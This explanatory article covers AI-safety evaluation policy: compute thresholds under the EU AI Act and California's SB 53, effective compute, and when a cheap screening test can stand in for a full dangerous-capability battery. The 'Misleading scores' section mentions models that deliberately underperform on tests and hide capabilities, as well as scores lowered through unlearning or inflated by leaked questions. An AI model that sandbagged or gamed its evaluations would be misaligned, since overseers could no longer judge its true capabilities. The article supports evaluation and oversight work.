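The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. That total includes any later fine-tuning, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. The law relies mainly on transparency, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Both laws use their thresholds to determine which developers have extra duties, not whether a particular model is dangerous.

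In Ren and colleagues' study, the computing power used in training was a good guide to how models ranked on hazardous knowledge. But a fixed threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic, explaining its policy, gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using a ninth as many, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If the threshold were 10²⁵, the new model would fall well below it.

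The threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety part of the EU code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they warned that the threshold may have worked when only a handful of models exceeded it but might soon stop working. As computing power grows and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold can cover models that are no longer among the most advanced while excluding smaller ones that are dangerous.

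Developers have tried to solve this with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements without a new training run. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months and a sixfold one about ten.

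Both companies' current policies replace these numbers with broader judgements. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it followed a numerical trigger, even a badly chosen one. The auditor would find it much harder to show that the company was wrong to call a model only slightly more capable.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because frequent deadlines left its teams less time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. With a reliable screening test, the company could check models often and run the full battery only on those that needed it.

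### Misleading scores

Developers may train models to do well on the screening test, especially if it is a general benchmark that customers look at. If the models used to calibrate the screen had this training, evaluators can set the threshold too high. Suppose the training raised those models' quiz scores by 10 points, and evaluators find that dangerous models tend to score at least 80. A new model that is just as dangerous but has had no such training could score only 70, and the evaluators would clear it. Inflating a new model's own score would at worst lead to an unnecessary battery.

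Developers have the opposite incentive with a test of hazardous knowledge, because a low score means less testing. They can lower the score through unlearning, which an attacker with access to the weights may be able to reverse.

Leaked questions cause similar errors. A model that has seen the answers will score too high. If the calibration models saw them too, later models that haven't will score low by comparison and seem safer than they are. Evaluators can check for leaks by keeping some questions private and comparing results on the private and public ones.

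The check needs a fairly large set of private questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of the public questions right and 70% of the private ones. With 200 questions of each, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, so the 10-point gap is probably real. With 50 of each, the standard error is 8.6 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The two sets also have to be equally hard, which evaluators can confirm by testing models that finished training before the public set came out. Evaluators also need a supply of new private questions, because the old ones may not stay private for long if they are sent to a company's servers with every test.

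Weak elicitation is harder to detect. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including asking the model to reason step by step and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and evaluators keep the best. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track these omissions.

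Poor elicitation is particularly harmful if it affects the full battery more than the cheap test. Better tools can greatly raise scores on long agent tasks but have little effect on a multiple-choice quiz. If evaluators calibrate the cheap test with weak elicitation, an attacker who puts in more effort could score well above the prediction for the full battery. According to ailabwatch, OpenAI's framework treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do.

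A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of covert capabilities stronger than the company believes as a limitation of its analysis.

The usual protection against all these errors is a safety margin. In the worked example, a developer could assume that every model's true score on the full battery is half a standard deviation higher than predicted. To keep the risk at 1% under that assumption, the developer would have to run the battery on 44% of models instead of 24% at a correlation of 0.90, and on 73% instead of 47% at 0.73. A margin this large would cancel much of the reduction in testing.

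Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. The 2024 review found that the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

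A developer can also allow a margin by acting before any model reaches the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 2026 filing that it had met its threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of existing models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Using a forecast to trigger the decision early, as Anthropic did, is much safer than using one to clear a model.

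### Checking the models that were cleared

A developer cannot measure how many dangerous models it has missed unless it has battery results for some of the models it cleared. The most direct solution is to run the full battery on a random sample of cleared models.

Counting dangerous models among those checked, however, gives very little information unless the sample is large. If n randomly chosen models all prove harmless, the highest plausible rate of danger at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. A developer would need 299 harmless results in a row to show that fewer than 1% of cleared models are dangerous. A developer that cleared 76 of 100 models and checked a tenth of those would have eight results. Even if all eight were harmless, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

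The developer can learn much more from eight batteries if it compares each result with the predicted score. At a correlation of 0.90, the average prediction error across eight models has a standard error of 0.15 standard deviations. If full-battery scores had drifted half a standard deviation above the predictions, the average error would probably be about three times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the calibration is wrong. The developer could then lower its cut-off before it had missed a dangerous model. It would run 32 batteries in total, instead of one for each of the 100 models.

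The developer could also test more of the models just below the cut-off. In the example with a correlation of 0.90, the 4% of cleared models closest to the cut-off account for more than 40% of the expected misses. The developer should still choose some models at random from the whole cleared group, because the expected pattern of misses depends on the calibration that the check is meant to test.

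If the developer has already published a cleared model's weights, the result comes too late for that model and can only improve the cut-off for later ones.

Outside reviews of developers' decisions have begun, but they do not work this way. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. So specialists can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even after a detailed assessment, and any error in that assessment carries over to a screening test trained on its results.

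Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, can also request an outside review of all or part of a report. The required reviews cover models already known to be highly capable, but checking whether a screening test works also requires examining models that seem safe.

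The Russian news report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for outside audits that would cover its dangerous-capability tests and would not depend on the release of a new model. Auditors with such access could also choose which cleared models to retest, so the developer could not steer them towards easy cases.

### Conditions for trusting a screen

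A developer could reasonably skip the battery for a model if the screen met the following conditions. The developer can test each condition, and should run the battery if any of them fails.

1. **The predictions work on new models.** Before running the battery on 20 recent models, evaluators write down a predicted score for each, along with an upper limit that the model should have only a 1% chance of exceeding. If two or more models exceed their limits, the calibration is probably wrong, because this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

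2. **The calibration models include some close to the danger line.** If there are none on the dangerous side, the developer can use the screen only for models far below the line.

3. **The new model resembles the calibration models.** Its cheap score should be within their range, and its developer should not have used a new training method or trained it heavily for a dangerous task. Toxicologists apply the same principle when they state which chemicals an assay covers.

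4. **The cheap test is still hard enough.** The strongest calibration models should score clearly below the maximum, or the test will be saturated and unable to detect a stronger model.

5. **Extra elicitation makes little difference.** Evaluators give a few models better tools, more attempts and more computing power on the costly test. If the scores rise by more than the safety margin, the cut-off is too lenient.

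6. **Private and public questions give similar results.** A gap larger than chance can explain suggests that the model has seen the questions or trained on similar ones.

7. **The screen works for each danger separately.** Good predictions in chemistry do not justify skipping a cyber test, and a screen for capability does not replace direct tests of safeguards.

8. **Random checks continue and the developer publishes the results.** The published figures should include how many cleared models the evaluators retested, how far the predictions were off and how many of the models proved dangerous. If a check finds a dangerous model, the developer should stop using the screen until evaluators have found the cause and retested the other cleared models most likely to share it.
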